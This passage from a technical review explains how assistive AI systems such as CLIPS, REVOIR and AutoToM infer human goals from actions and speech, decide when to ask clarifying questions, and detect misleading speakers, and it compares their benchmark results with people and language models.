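CLIPS starts helping before it is sure of the goal. For each action the robot could take next, the program estimates the cost of reaching each possible goal, averages these costs using the posterior probabilities as weights, and picks the action with the lowest average:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{words, steps})\; Q_g(s, a)$$

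Here $a$ is an action by the robot, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the same cost estimate that the Boltzmann policy uses. In the maze, the sum also runs over the four cost functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drop any hypothesis with a weight below 0.02 to avoid replanning for goals the person almost certainly doesn't have.

### The safer of two doors

In one of their mazes, the human player asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the more likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. The next table uses invented costs, with a probability of two thirds for blue and one third for green. A cost of 100 means that nobody can reach the gem any more.

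| Robot opens | Cost if she wants blue | Cost if she wants green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 2 | 10 | 100 | 40.0 |
| Door 3 | 11 | 12 | 11.3 |

Door 3 is slightly worse for the more likely goal but much better on average. Door 2 would be the better choice only if the robot were more than about 99% sure that the goal was the blue gem. The probabilities therefore don't have to be very accurate, although a badly overconfident utterance model could still raise the blue gem's probability above that threshold.

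The robot could instead pick one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follow the best plan for that goal. In the actual maze, a version of CLIPS that did this opened Door 2 in 66% of cases, while the version that averaged costs opened Door 3.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging costs in this way is a standard shortcut called the QMDP approximation. Its weakness is that it assumes the robot's uncertainty will disappear after one more action, whatever that action is. This assumption comes from $Q_g$, which is the cost of reaching the goal if both players pursue $g$ from the next step on.

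Suppose Door 3 now leads only to the green gem. Opening it costs 100 if she wants blue and still costs 12 if she wants green, so the average costs are 40 for Door 2 and 70.7 for Door 3. If the robot could ask which gem she wants, at a cost of 1, and then open the right door, the average would be 11.7. QMDP gives asking a cost of 11.7, but it gives the same cost to standing still for as long as the question would take, because it assumes that the robot will know the goal after either action. A robot that followed QMDP strictly could therefore stand still turn after turn and never learn which gem she wants.

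CLIPS has no questions among its actions, so it couldn't ask one even if the formula included the value of an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing QMDP with belief-space planning, which considers how each action would change the robot's beliefs and would therefore distinguish asking a question from pausing.

### The 2024 evaluation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome. In each problem, the assistant has to help a human who has taken some actions and given an instruction that usually doesn't fully specify what she wants. For example, she puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. Each maze problem has only one instruction, because more would have made the goal obvious, while ten of the VirtualHome problems have several.

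One hundred people in the United States each judged 15 of the maze problems. They ticked the gems that seemed likely to be the goal and the keys or doors that the robot should deal with.

The words-only and actions-only baselines are CLIPS with one of the two likelihoods removed. Both still plan a route to every gem, so comparing them with CLIPS shows how much the missing evidence contributes. The literal listener lists the commands that someone could give the robot in the current state, uses a language model to score the instruction under each one, then samples a command and carries it out. It does not consider goals. An "efficient" version carries out the command with the least effort, such as by opening the nearest blue door, and a "naive" version chooses at random among the objects that fit. The last baseline, GPT-4V, received a picture of the maze and the same instructions as the participants.

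The next table gives the maze results. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right keys and doors that it chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS. The last two columns show correlations with the participants' average answers about the goal and about how to help.

| | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Correlation, goal | Correlation, help |
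|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

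No method could reach 1 in the first column, because some problems don't contain enough evidence to tell the gems apart. Chance is 0.25, so the human's steps before the instruction reveal little by themselves. But combining them with her words raises the probability of the true goal to 0.74, from 0.55 with her words alone.

Comparing the words-only baseline with the literal listener shows the benefit of considering why someone would give an instruction. Neither uses the human's actions, but the words-only baseline was much better at choosing keys and doors. For example, when the human asks for one red key but needs two, the literal listener doesn't pick up both. The comparison of plan lengths is less fair to the literal listener, because its robot stops helping once it has carried out the command, leaving the human to finish alone.

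CLIPS scored higher than people, but the difference in the first column is small compared with the standard errors (0.05 for CLIPS and 0.04 for people), so it is weak evidence that CLIPS infers goals better. The difference in choosing how to help is clearer.

The household results have no human comparison.

| | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
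| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

These problems had 6 to 12 possible goals, many of which differed only in the number of items. CLIPS always fetched everything the human needed, plus a few extras. The words-only baseline also fetched nearly everything, but many of the items it chose were unnecessary, because an instruction like "the forks and knives" doesn't specify a number and this baseline ignores the plates already on the table.

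Both sets of problems favor CLIPS in some ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote them, although they based the scenarios on communication they had seen in exploratory studies. Once the robot started helping, a program played the human. It followed a correct plan for as long as possible, replanned when necessary, and gave up on the robot only when the robot's behavior was ten times more likely to be random than to be part of a plan for the human's true goal. This simulated human plans much as CLIPS assumes people do, and never changes her mind or tells the robot that it has the wrong key. The plan lengths therefore show how well CLIPS helps someone who fits its model. As in the 2023 experiment, no baseline used a simpler way of scoring words.

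### Updating the posterior while helping

These tests used an offline version of CLIPS, which stopped updating its posterior when it started to help so that it had the same information as the participants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested an online version that keeps learning from the human's later steps. The next table compares both versions with the method that samples one goal. Each cell gives precision, recall and plan length, with plan length again relative to offline CLIPS.

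| | Mazes | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, offline | 0.97 / 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| CLIPS, online | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 1.00 / 1.12 |
| CLIPS, one sampled goal | 0.91 / 0.91 / 1.09 | 0.59 / 0.65 / 1.22 |
| Actions only, offline | 0.43 / 0.40 / 1.68 | 0.61 / 0.84 / 1.30 |
| Actions only, online | 0.88 / 0.90 / 1.15 | 0.84 / 0.92 / 1.03 |

Offline CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in one of the 30 mazes, where the human's early steps were a poor route to the gem she wanted, and it confidently gave the wrong help. Sampling a goal worked better in that maze because it sometimes picked the right gem by chance. Online CLIPS chose the right help in all 30 mazes, so it evidently used the human's later steps to correct the mistake in time.

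An assistant that ignores the human's words can also make up for much of what it loses by continuing to watch her. In the mazes, the actions-only baseline's recall rose from 0.40 to 0.90. In the household, the baseline produced shorter plans on average than online CLIPS, but only because of one problem in which CLIPS and the simulated human blocked each other indefinitely. An instruction seems to help most when the robot has to commit early or can't keep watching.

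### Newer models on similar mazes

GPT-4V's result is now mainly of historical interest. Saad and colleagues adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes for their written problems. With seven worked examples, GPT-4o identified the intended gem in 85% of the 20 problems and DeepSeek-R1 in 80%, compared with 80% for people. GPT-4o also did slightly better than people at choosing the best actions (92.5% against 86.2%). But when the prompt contained only the two walkthroughs that the participants had seen, GPT-4o's accuracy on gems fell to 50% and DeepSeek-R1's to 60%. Each problem counts for five percentage points, so the small differences from people mean little, but the effect of the examples is large.

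GPT-4V often misread pictures, but they are now less of an obstacle. When Ying and colleagues showed models images of the two-player mazes in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, OpenAI's o3 had a correlation of 0.81 with people's goal judgments, about the same as the 0.78 for explicit inverse planning, while GPT-4o reached only 0.36. o3 still had some trouble with unfamiliar rules. In single-player mazes, its correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.52 when one key could open every door of its color, while that of inverse planning fell only from 0.79 to 0.75.

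Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes CLIPS as much more reliable than language models alone. CLIPS was clearly much more reliable than GPT-4V, but the gap is much smaller in the later results with o3, at least for inferring goals in mazes with the usual rules, and o3 is itself more than a year old.

### Learning to interpret ambiguous instructions

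A neural network can also learn from examples to interpret ambiguous instructions, without an explicit planner or utterance likelihood. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, called FISER. They used HandMeThat, a text-based household benchmark in which a simulated person does part of a task and then makes a request such as "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she has been putting books into a box, she probably wants a book.

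Their network can start by predicting her own subgoal, such as getting all the books into the box. It then predicts what she wants the robot to do, such as hand her a particular book, replaces her instruction with this prediction, and works out the robot's actions. The network has only about five million parameters, and Wan and colleagues trained it from scratch on the correct intermediate answers as well as the correct actions.

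The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. Level 1 instructions are unambiguous. At level 2, the person's earlier actions make clear what she means, and at level 3 the robot also has to consider why she chose those words. At level 4, the available information isn't enough to determine what she means, though a good guess about what people usually want can help. The table shows success rates in percent when the robot gets only one try.

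| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, actions directly | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, robot's task first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Network, actions directly | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Network, robot's task first | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Network, subgoal and task first | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

Predicting the robot's task first raised the network's success rate at every level, bringing the average to 64.5%. Both versions learned from the same benchmark, so this is good evidence for inferring the intention before choosing the actions. Training the two stages separately also worked better than training them together. Adding a prediction of the person's subgoal helped only at level 4 and considerably lowered the success rate at level 1, where the robot doesn't need to know the subgoal.

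The network did better than people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned in training what the benchmark's simulated people tend to want. That knowledge may not apply to a different household, whereas CLIPS can handle a new maze without retraining as long as someone supplies the maze's rules and layout. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

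FISER also acts on its single most probable interpretation. In the maze with two red doors, a robot that did this would open Door 2, even with a one-in-three chance that the human wanted the green gem. Wan and colleagues gave the robot one instruction and did not let it ask questions, because they wanted it to handle ambiguity without always needing clarification.

### Deciding when to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the robot's choice by more than the question costs. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. If $z$ is a possible answer and $c$ is the cost of asking, the robot should ask when

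$$\min_a \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(a) \;-\; \sum_z P(z)\,\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid z)\,Q_g(a) \;>\; c$$

In the original two-door example, the best door has an average cost of 11.3, and knowing which gem is the goal would reduce this to 10.7. That saving of about 0.7 is less than the question's cost of 1, so the robot should open Door 3 without asking. In the altered maze, knowing the gem would reduce the average cost from 40 to 10.7, a saving of 29.3, so the robot should ask.

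Many systems instead measure how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the goal, which is called information gain. By this measure the two questions are equally good, since each answer provides 0.92 bits of information about the gem. Information gain doesn't measure whether the answer would change what the robot does.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system for a kitchen robot that asks a question when its uncertainty about the recipe exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily. BALI chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain, such as "Do you want red or white sauce?"

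In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI's top guess about the recipe was right 57.5% of the time when it asked no questions. With about two questions per session, this rose to 75.2% using a small language model and 78.9% using a larger one. Unnecessary steps fell by a smaller proportion than wrong guesses, from 4.9 per session to 4.1 and 3.1, so learning the recipe evidently doesn't prevent every mistake. Ghose and colleagues also ran three sessions with a real robot, but these were demonstrations with members of their own research group.

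Other researchers use information gain to train the assistant. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that without a signal for reduced uncertainty, language models fall back on safe, generic questions that reveal little. In *Value of Information* (2026), a language model estimates how ambiguous the request is, how serious a wrong action would be and how much effort a question would demand of the user. The four test settings include flight booking and the game 20 Questions. Booking a flight justifies more questions than the game does because a mistake is more serious.

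*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of information to open-ended conversation. Its method, REVOIR, supplies the step that CLIPS lacked. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected benefit outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

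REVOIR was tested on 2,000 ambiguous questions like those people might type into a search engine. Versions that used uncertainty or information gain gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. REVOIR asked fewer when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because giving an answer would also reveal what the user wanted. In tests with a smaller Llama model, it was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell.

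On a second benchmark, the assistant planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles appeared in its prompt and 56.0% for new users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. With no profiles in the prompt, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, roughly matching an assistant that always asked, while asking about an eleventh as many questions. Part of REVOIR's advantage over the trained model may come from keeping an explicit list of likely preferences rather than from choosing better moments to ask.

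General-purpose models can ask for too little clarification or too much. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little when its reasoning effort was set above low, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer. In *PACT* (2026), which studies a robot working with people over a series of tasks, assistants prompted with a few examples often kept asking at a high rate, especially when the scene or the human partner changed.

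REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that prepares for another. Suppose a user wants one of four equally likely gems, and the robot should open a door only if it is at least 60% sure which gem the user wants. A yes-or-no question that rules out two gems leaves it 50% sure, so it still shouldn't open a door. A second question would identify the gem, but a program that looks only one question ahead never asks the first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats this dependence between questions as essential to the problem, and trains assistants to ask questions within a limit that users set on their own effort. REVOIR's tests used language models as users, so they couldn't show whether people would tire of answering.

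## Asking whether an utterance is likely, and speakers who mislead

CLIPS needs the language model's probability for the exact words of a request, which not every provider makes available. In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored speech with GPT-4o, which provided probabilities only for its five most likely responses. So they described the speaker, showed the model what she had said, and asked it to answer "A" if this was likely or "B" if it was unlikely. They used the probability of "A" as the score.

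This kind of score, a judged plausibility, measures how readily the model calls a sentence likely, which is different from how often the speaker would say it. Suppose a woman says, "Kindly furnish me with the scarlet key." The request is clear, but hardly anyone talks like that. The table compares it with an ordinary request, using invented figures.

| | String probability if she wants red | If she wants blue | Judged plausibility if she wants red | If she wants blue |
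|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you hand me the red key?" | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "Kindly furnish me with the scarlet key." | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-14}$ | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The odd sentence is a hundred billion times less probable as a string than the ordinary one. That alone wouldn't change the posterior, since only the ratio between hypotheses matters. But the ratio also falls from 100 to 10, because under the red-key prompt "red" gets nearly all the probability and "scarlet" gets little. With equal priors, this lowers the posterior for the red key from 99% to 91%. With judged plausibility instead, the posterior is 98% for the ordinary sentence and 97% for the odd one, since the two mean the same thing.

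However, judged plausibilities don't have to sum to one over everything the speaker could say. A model can rate a thousand different requests as likely from the same person, so a vague hypothesis isn't penalized for being vague. Suppose one hypothesis is that the speaker wants the red key, and another is that she wants one of six keys, each equally likely. A request for the red key is about six times as probable under the first hypothesis, which should raise that hypothesis's probability from 50% to 86%. But a model asked whether the request is likely could give 0.95 under both hypotheses, which would leave the first at 50%.

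The same problem can make a model miss an implicature. "Some of the doors are locked" is true when all of them are, so a model may rate it as likely even though the speaker would probably have said "all". On the other hand, a model asked for a judgment can apply a theory of the speaker, for example, that someone who wants to mislead will name the wrong place. This makes the method attractive for modeling speakers who aren't trying to help.

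### Helping or hindering

In an example from the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, Kevin asks Jessica where the magazine is. She says she found one in the bedroom cabinet, but he looks there and finds nothing. Jessica may have been mistaken or may have lied, but the question adds that she knows what is in the cabinet, so the right answer is that she was trying to stop Kevin from finding the magazine.

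The benchmark has 900 questions about 225 scenes in VirtualHome, each told partly in video and partly in text. A third of the questions ask what a person believes about an object's location, a third ask whether a person's social goal is to help, to hinder or neither, and a third ask what one person thinks the other wants. Each question supplies assumptions about the variables it doesn't ask about, so that the answer is clear.

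LIMP, the system that Shi and colleagues tested on these questions, begins by having Gemini 1.5 Pro list the actions in the video. GPT-4o merges this list with the text and turns each of the three possible answers into a hypothesis $H$ about all three variables. LIMP then goes through everything the person did and said:

$$P(H \mid a_{1:T}, u_{1:T}) \propto P(H)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t, H)\,\pi(u_t \mid h_t, H)$$

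Here $h_t$ is what happened before step $t$, including the starting state. The paper's main text describes the $\pi$ terms as probabilities of actions and utterances, but according to the supplement, each is the probability that GPT-4o answers "A". LIMP therefore scores both actions and utterances by how plausible GPT-4o judges them to be. The prompt includes the person's beliefs and social goal but no rule about when people lie.

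The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 33%.

| | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the true actions, so misreading the video doesn't explain most of its errors. Without inverse planning, the step that scores the hypotheses one by one, LIMP scored 55.3%, so most of the gain came from that step.

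Errors in perception can still lead to wrong inferences. In one scene, Sarah sends Michael to a bathroom cabinet that contains no wine. Gemini wrongly detected him taking wine from it, so LIMP inferred that the wine had been there all along and that Sarah was helping.

### Is a lie easier to produce than to see through?

Shi and colleagues argue that LIMP does better because a language model can easily produce a lie when told what the speaker believes and wants, but has much more trouble working out from a lie that the speaker wants to hinder someone. Gemini's mistakes fit this account. When Jessica knowingly sent Michael to a fridge with no beer in it, Gemini reasoned that she had told him where to look and was therefore helping.

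But LIMP only judges sentences that someone has already said. It never produces a lie, and Shi and colleagues don't report testing how well the models lie on request. Some of the improvement may come from breaking one hard question into many small ones, whether or not the model can lie easily. The forward direction also isn't easy for every model. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance as LIMP's judge, and its answers suggested that it didn't understand hindering at all.

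*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports better evidence for an asymmetry, though not one about lies. On BigToM, a set of short stories about a single character, GPT-4o was better at predicting the character's belief or action from what she had perceived than at inferring her belief from her action. Its predictions were right 96.0% of the time when her belief was true and 88.5% when it was false, while its inferences were right 63.5% and 62.0% of the time. Explicit inference raised the last two figures to 73.0% and 78.5%, but made little overall difference to the predictions, which were already accurate.

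Their results also make LIMP's lead look smaller. When GPT-4o was given the merged text that LIMP extracts from each scene, it scored 63.6% on the 900 questions, 13 points below LIMP rather than 26. A different prompt or version of GPT-4o may explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues found that even the true actions helped little.

### Choosing the mental variables automatically

LIMP uses the same three variables for every question. AutoToM chooses them to suit the story. It starts with the last event and the few variables that the question seems to need, has a language model propose values for them, and scores each link between them with a likely-or-unlikely question. For example, it may ask whether a belief is likely given an observation. It then computes the probability of each answer and rates the whole model $M$ by

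$$U(M) = -H(P_M) - 0.02\,|M|$$

where $H(P_M)$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of uncertainty, and $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables. If $U$ is above −0.693, AutoToM accepts the most probable answer. Otherwise it adds the variable that improves $U$ most, and if no variable helps enough, it brings in an earlier event.

In one BigToM story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM first used only the state of the roses, her observation and her belief. This gave a 0.50 probability that she believed the roses were fresh, so $U$ was −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just too low. After AutoToM added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rose to 0.97 and $U$ to −0.195.

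The threshold is lenient, since with two possible answers and two hidden variables, a probability of about 64% is enough to stop. $U$ also measures confidence rather than accuracy, so a model that gave 97% to the wrong belief would score as well as one that gave 97% to the right belief.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested AutoToM on BigToM, MuMA-ToM and three other benchmarks, always with GPT-4o. The next table shows accuracy in percent.

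| | Average of five benchmarks | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| AutoToM | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| AutoToM, model specified by hand | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| AutoToM, no added variables | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| AutoToM, standard single-agent model throughout | 72.0 | 50.8 |
| AutoToM, last event only | 68.7 | 78.3 |
| AutoToM, all events | 78.0 | 79.3 |

Automatic selection scored less than two points lower on average than specifying the model by hand. The standard single-agent model did badly on MuMA-ToM, presumably because it has no variable for what one person thinks another wants. Choosing the relevant events was more accurate than using every event and took slightly more than half as many tokens, but AutoToM still called the language model about 30 times per question. In the conference version of *AutoToM*, its average rose to 82.4%, compared with 73.9% for o3-mini, a small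 OpenAI reasoning model.

### Misleading without lying

AutoToM chooses its variables automatically, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues wrote part of its assumptions about speakers by hand. Under its prompt for judging speech, a helper's words are likely if they strictly reflect her belief, while a hinderer's words are likely if they differ from her belief and unlikely if they reflect it. The prompt for actions has similar rules, for example that a hinderer will probably take an object away from where the other person wants it. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, says that inference of this kind "essentially relies on human-guided reasoning chains".

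The rule for speech fits MuMA-ToM suspiciously well. The program that generated the benchmark's conversations made any character who wanted to hinder another give an answer that contradicted her own belief. AutoToM scored 77.0% on the social-goal questions, while LIMP, which has no such rule, scored 67.7%. None of the ablations removes the rule, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from it.

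People can also mislead by telling the truth. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the spy can mislead only this way. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the spy receives a different one, such as "apple". At first, no player knows who the spy is, including the spy. The players take turns describing their words, and no description may contradict the player's own word. A spy who has worked out her role might say, "It's a popular fruit." She believes this, so AutoToM's rule would treat the statement as unlikely from someone who wants to mislead.

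The language-model players in this game won as the spy about 10% of the time when they didn't try to infer who was who before speaking, and about 14% of the time when they did. A version that also checked descriptions with a theorem prover won 17% of the time. Blending in with true statements evidently takes some understanding of what the other players will conclude.

In a more general theory, the hinderer would choose words by their effect on the listener, as speakers do in the rational speech act model, but would prefer words that leave the listener with less belief in the truth. In the earlier example, a helpful speaker who knows that every door is locked says "some" a third of the time. A hinderer who is not allowed to lie, and who weights each word by the inverse of the probability the literal listener gives the truth after hearing it, says "some" two thirds of the time. Hearing "some"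 therefore doubles the odds that the speaker is hindering, even though the sentence is true.

### Explicit inference or a direct question

AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o is weak evidence about what newer models need. Liao and colleagues provide a more recent comparison using PIP-ToM, their system that keeps separate records of what each character has seen. It starts with judged plausibility scores like AutoToM's. It then multiplies a hypothesis's score by a factor above 1 if the evidence available to a character supports the hypothesis, up to a maximum score of 1, or by a factor below 1 if the evidence contradicts it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting scores aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities.

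They also used MMToM-QA, which has 600 two-option questions about a person searching a home for an object. It tests whether a model can infer a goal from actions and involves no speech. The table again shows accuracy in percent.

| | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 63.6 | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4 | 96.7 | 69.3 |
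| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6 | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 asked directly | 85.5 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 91.3 |

On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4 asked directly scored higher than AutoToM with GPT-4o. PIP-ToM added 29 points to GPT-4o's score but only 9 to GPT-5.4's. On the social-goal questions, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% without help, so it can often recognize the motive behind a lie. The asymmetry that Shi and colleagues describe seems to be mostly a weakness of older models.

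On the goal questions in MMToM-QA, however, GPT-5.4 scored no better than a coin toss, and PIP-ToM raised its score by more than 40 points. A model can also average near 50% while being consistently wrong on some types of question. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, got only 1.3% of the goal questions right when the person's belief had changed during the search, far below chance. With PIP-ToM it got 85.3%.

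Results with small models also show how much these methods depend on the quality of the language model's judgments. On MuMA-ToM, AutoToM scored 37.8% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 30.1% with another model of similar size, which is roughly chance. PIP-ToM scored 85.1% and 83.9% with the same two models and the same descriptions of events. Apparently, a program can use a much weaker language model if the program itself does more of the matching of evidence to hypotheses.

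PDDL-Mind provides that structure without Bayesian inference. It translates a story into states and actions in a formal planning language and checks that each change follows the rules. Liao and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, it scored 88.0% on MuMA-ToM and 92.0% on the social-goal questions, the highest social-goal score of any system they list. It worked from text alone, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that much of the benefit of explicit methods comes from keeping an accurate record of events.

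### Does more reasoning help?

Asking a model directly may not work better when the model reasons for longer before it answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three other benchmarks about mental states. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another, and had mixed results on HiToM, which asks about beliefs nested up to four deep (what Anne thinks Bob thinks, and so on). On HiToM, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

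Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms this kind of inference, but their output limit may be a simpler explanation. They capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters at about four characters per token. The errors of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of these responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. When the researchers stopped the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if the limit was the problem.

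Other results suggest that extra reasoning makes little difference on simpler tasks. In *OmniToM* (2026), models labeled the beliefs of characters in 21 stories. GPT-5 was 92.0% accurate with low reasoning effort and 92.5% with medium, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 93% with or without reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which uses standard psychological tests and altered versions of them, reaches a conclusion more favorable to reasoning. All of these models are now at least a generation old, so we can't tell from these results whether the best current models still need explicit inference.

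### Training a small model to steer a large one

A language model can also learn to give better likelihoods. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained small models on 1,000 simulated household videos, labeled with each person's beliefs, goals and actions. They then used what a small model had learned to correct a much larger one:

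$$\bar\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{untrained}}(a)}$$

The fraction divides the small model's probability for an action after training by its probability before training. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the large model gives opening the fridge a probability of 0.4. If training raised the small model's probability for that action from 0.3 to 0.6, the corrected probability is 0.7. The large model keeps its general knowledge and doesn't need to be retrained.

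On MMToM-QA, Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.4% as a source of likelihoods without this correction and 81.3% with it. A trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% by itself. With the correction, accuracy stayed at about 80% when Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues moved the questions to unfamiliar settings such as a medieval castle or outer space. With text alone, the corrected model scored 77.8%, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini when asked directly. PIP-ToM has since reached 95.0% on the full benchmark with GPT-4o and no extra training, so better likelihoods for actions may matter less here than careful use of the evidence.

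This correction has so far been applied only to actions. Extending it to utterances would require many sentences from speakers whose goals and beliefs are known, including some who were trying to mislead. If a program like the one behind MuMA-ToM generated the lies, the small model would probably learn that program's rule for lying rather than how people mislead each other.

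## Goals that nobody listed in advance

In an example from Ma and colleagues, an assistant's list of possible user goals contains only cocoa and noodles, and the user says, "I'd like something refreshing." Suppose these words have a probability of 0.0002 if she wants cocoa and 0.0001 if she wants noodles. With equal priors, the posterior for cocoa is 67%. The words might have a much higher probability, say 0.008, if she wants lemonade, but the assistant never computes this because lemonade isn't on its list.

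Posterior probabilities must add up to one across the listed goals, so if the true goal is missing, its probability goes to the wrong ones. More evidence can make this worse. If she makes five remarks that each fit cocoa twice as well as noodles, cocoa reaches 97%, even if it explains all of them badly. This problem didn't arise in the maze tests of CLIPS, because each maze had four gems and the human always wanted one of them.

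### Why the list can't cover everything

Adding goals to the list makes inference slower. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) works out by how much when the evidence consists of actions. With $G$ goals, $T$ observed steps and a planning budget of $B$ per step, exact inference takes time proportional to $G \times B \times T$. The time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but that number can itself grow exponentially. In the paper's test game, Block Words, an onlooker guesses which word someone is building out of lettered blocks, and nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. In grocery shopping, twenty yes-or-no preferences, such as whether the user eats nuts, allow more than a million combinations.

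Interpreting speech multiplies the work again, because each plan can lead to many commands. With six salient actions per plan, the sixteen combinations of gem and cost function in a CLIPS maze give at most 656 pairs of plan and command. A thousand goals would give up to 164,000. Many of the commands would be identical and need scoring only once, but the planner would still have to find all the plans. According to Zhi-Xuan's thesis, the planning method behind CLIPS can handle hundreds of possible goals faster than real time. That is enough for Block Words, but no program can list every goal a person could express in a sentence.

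### Building the list during the conversation

Ma and colleagues' system, GOOD ("Goals for Open-ended Dialogue"), starts with almost no goals on its list and adds more as the user talks. Each goal is a plain-language sentence, such as "I want cocoa".

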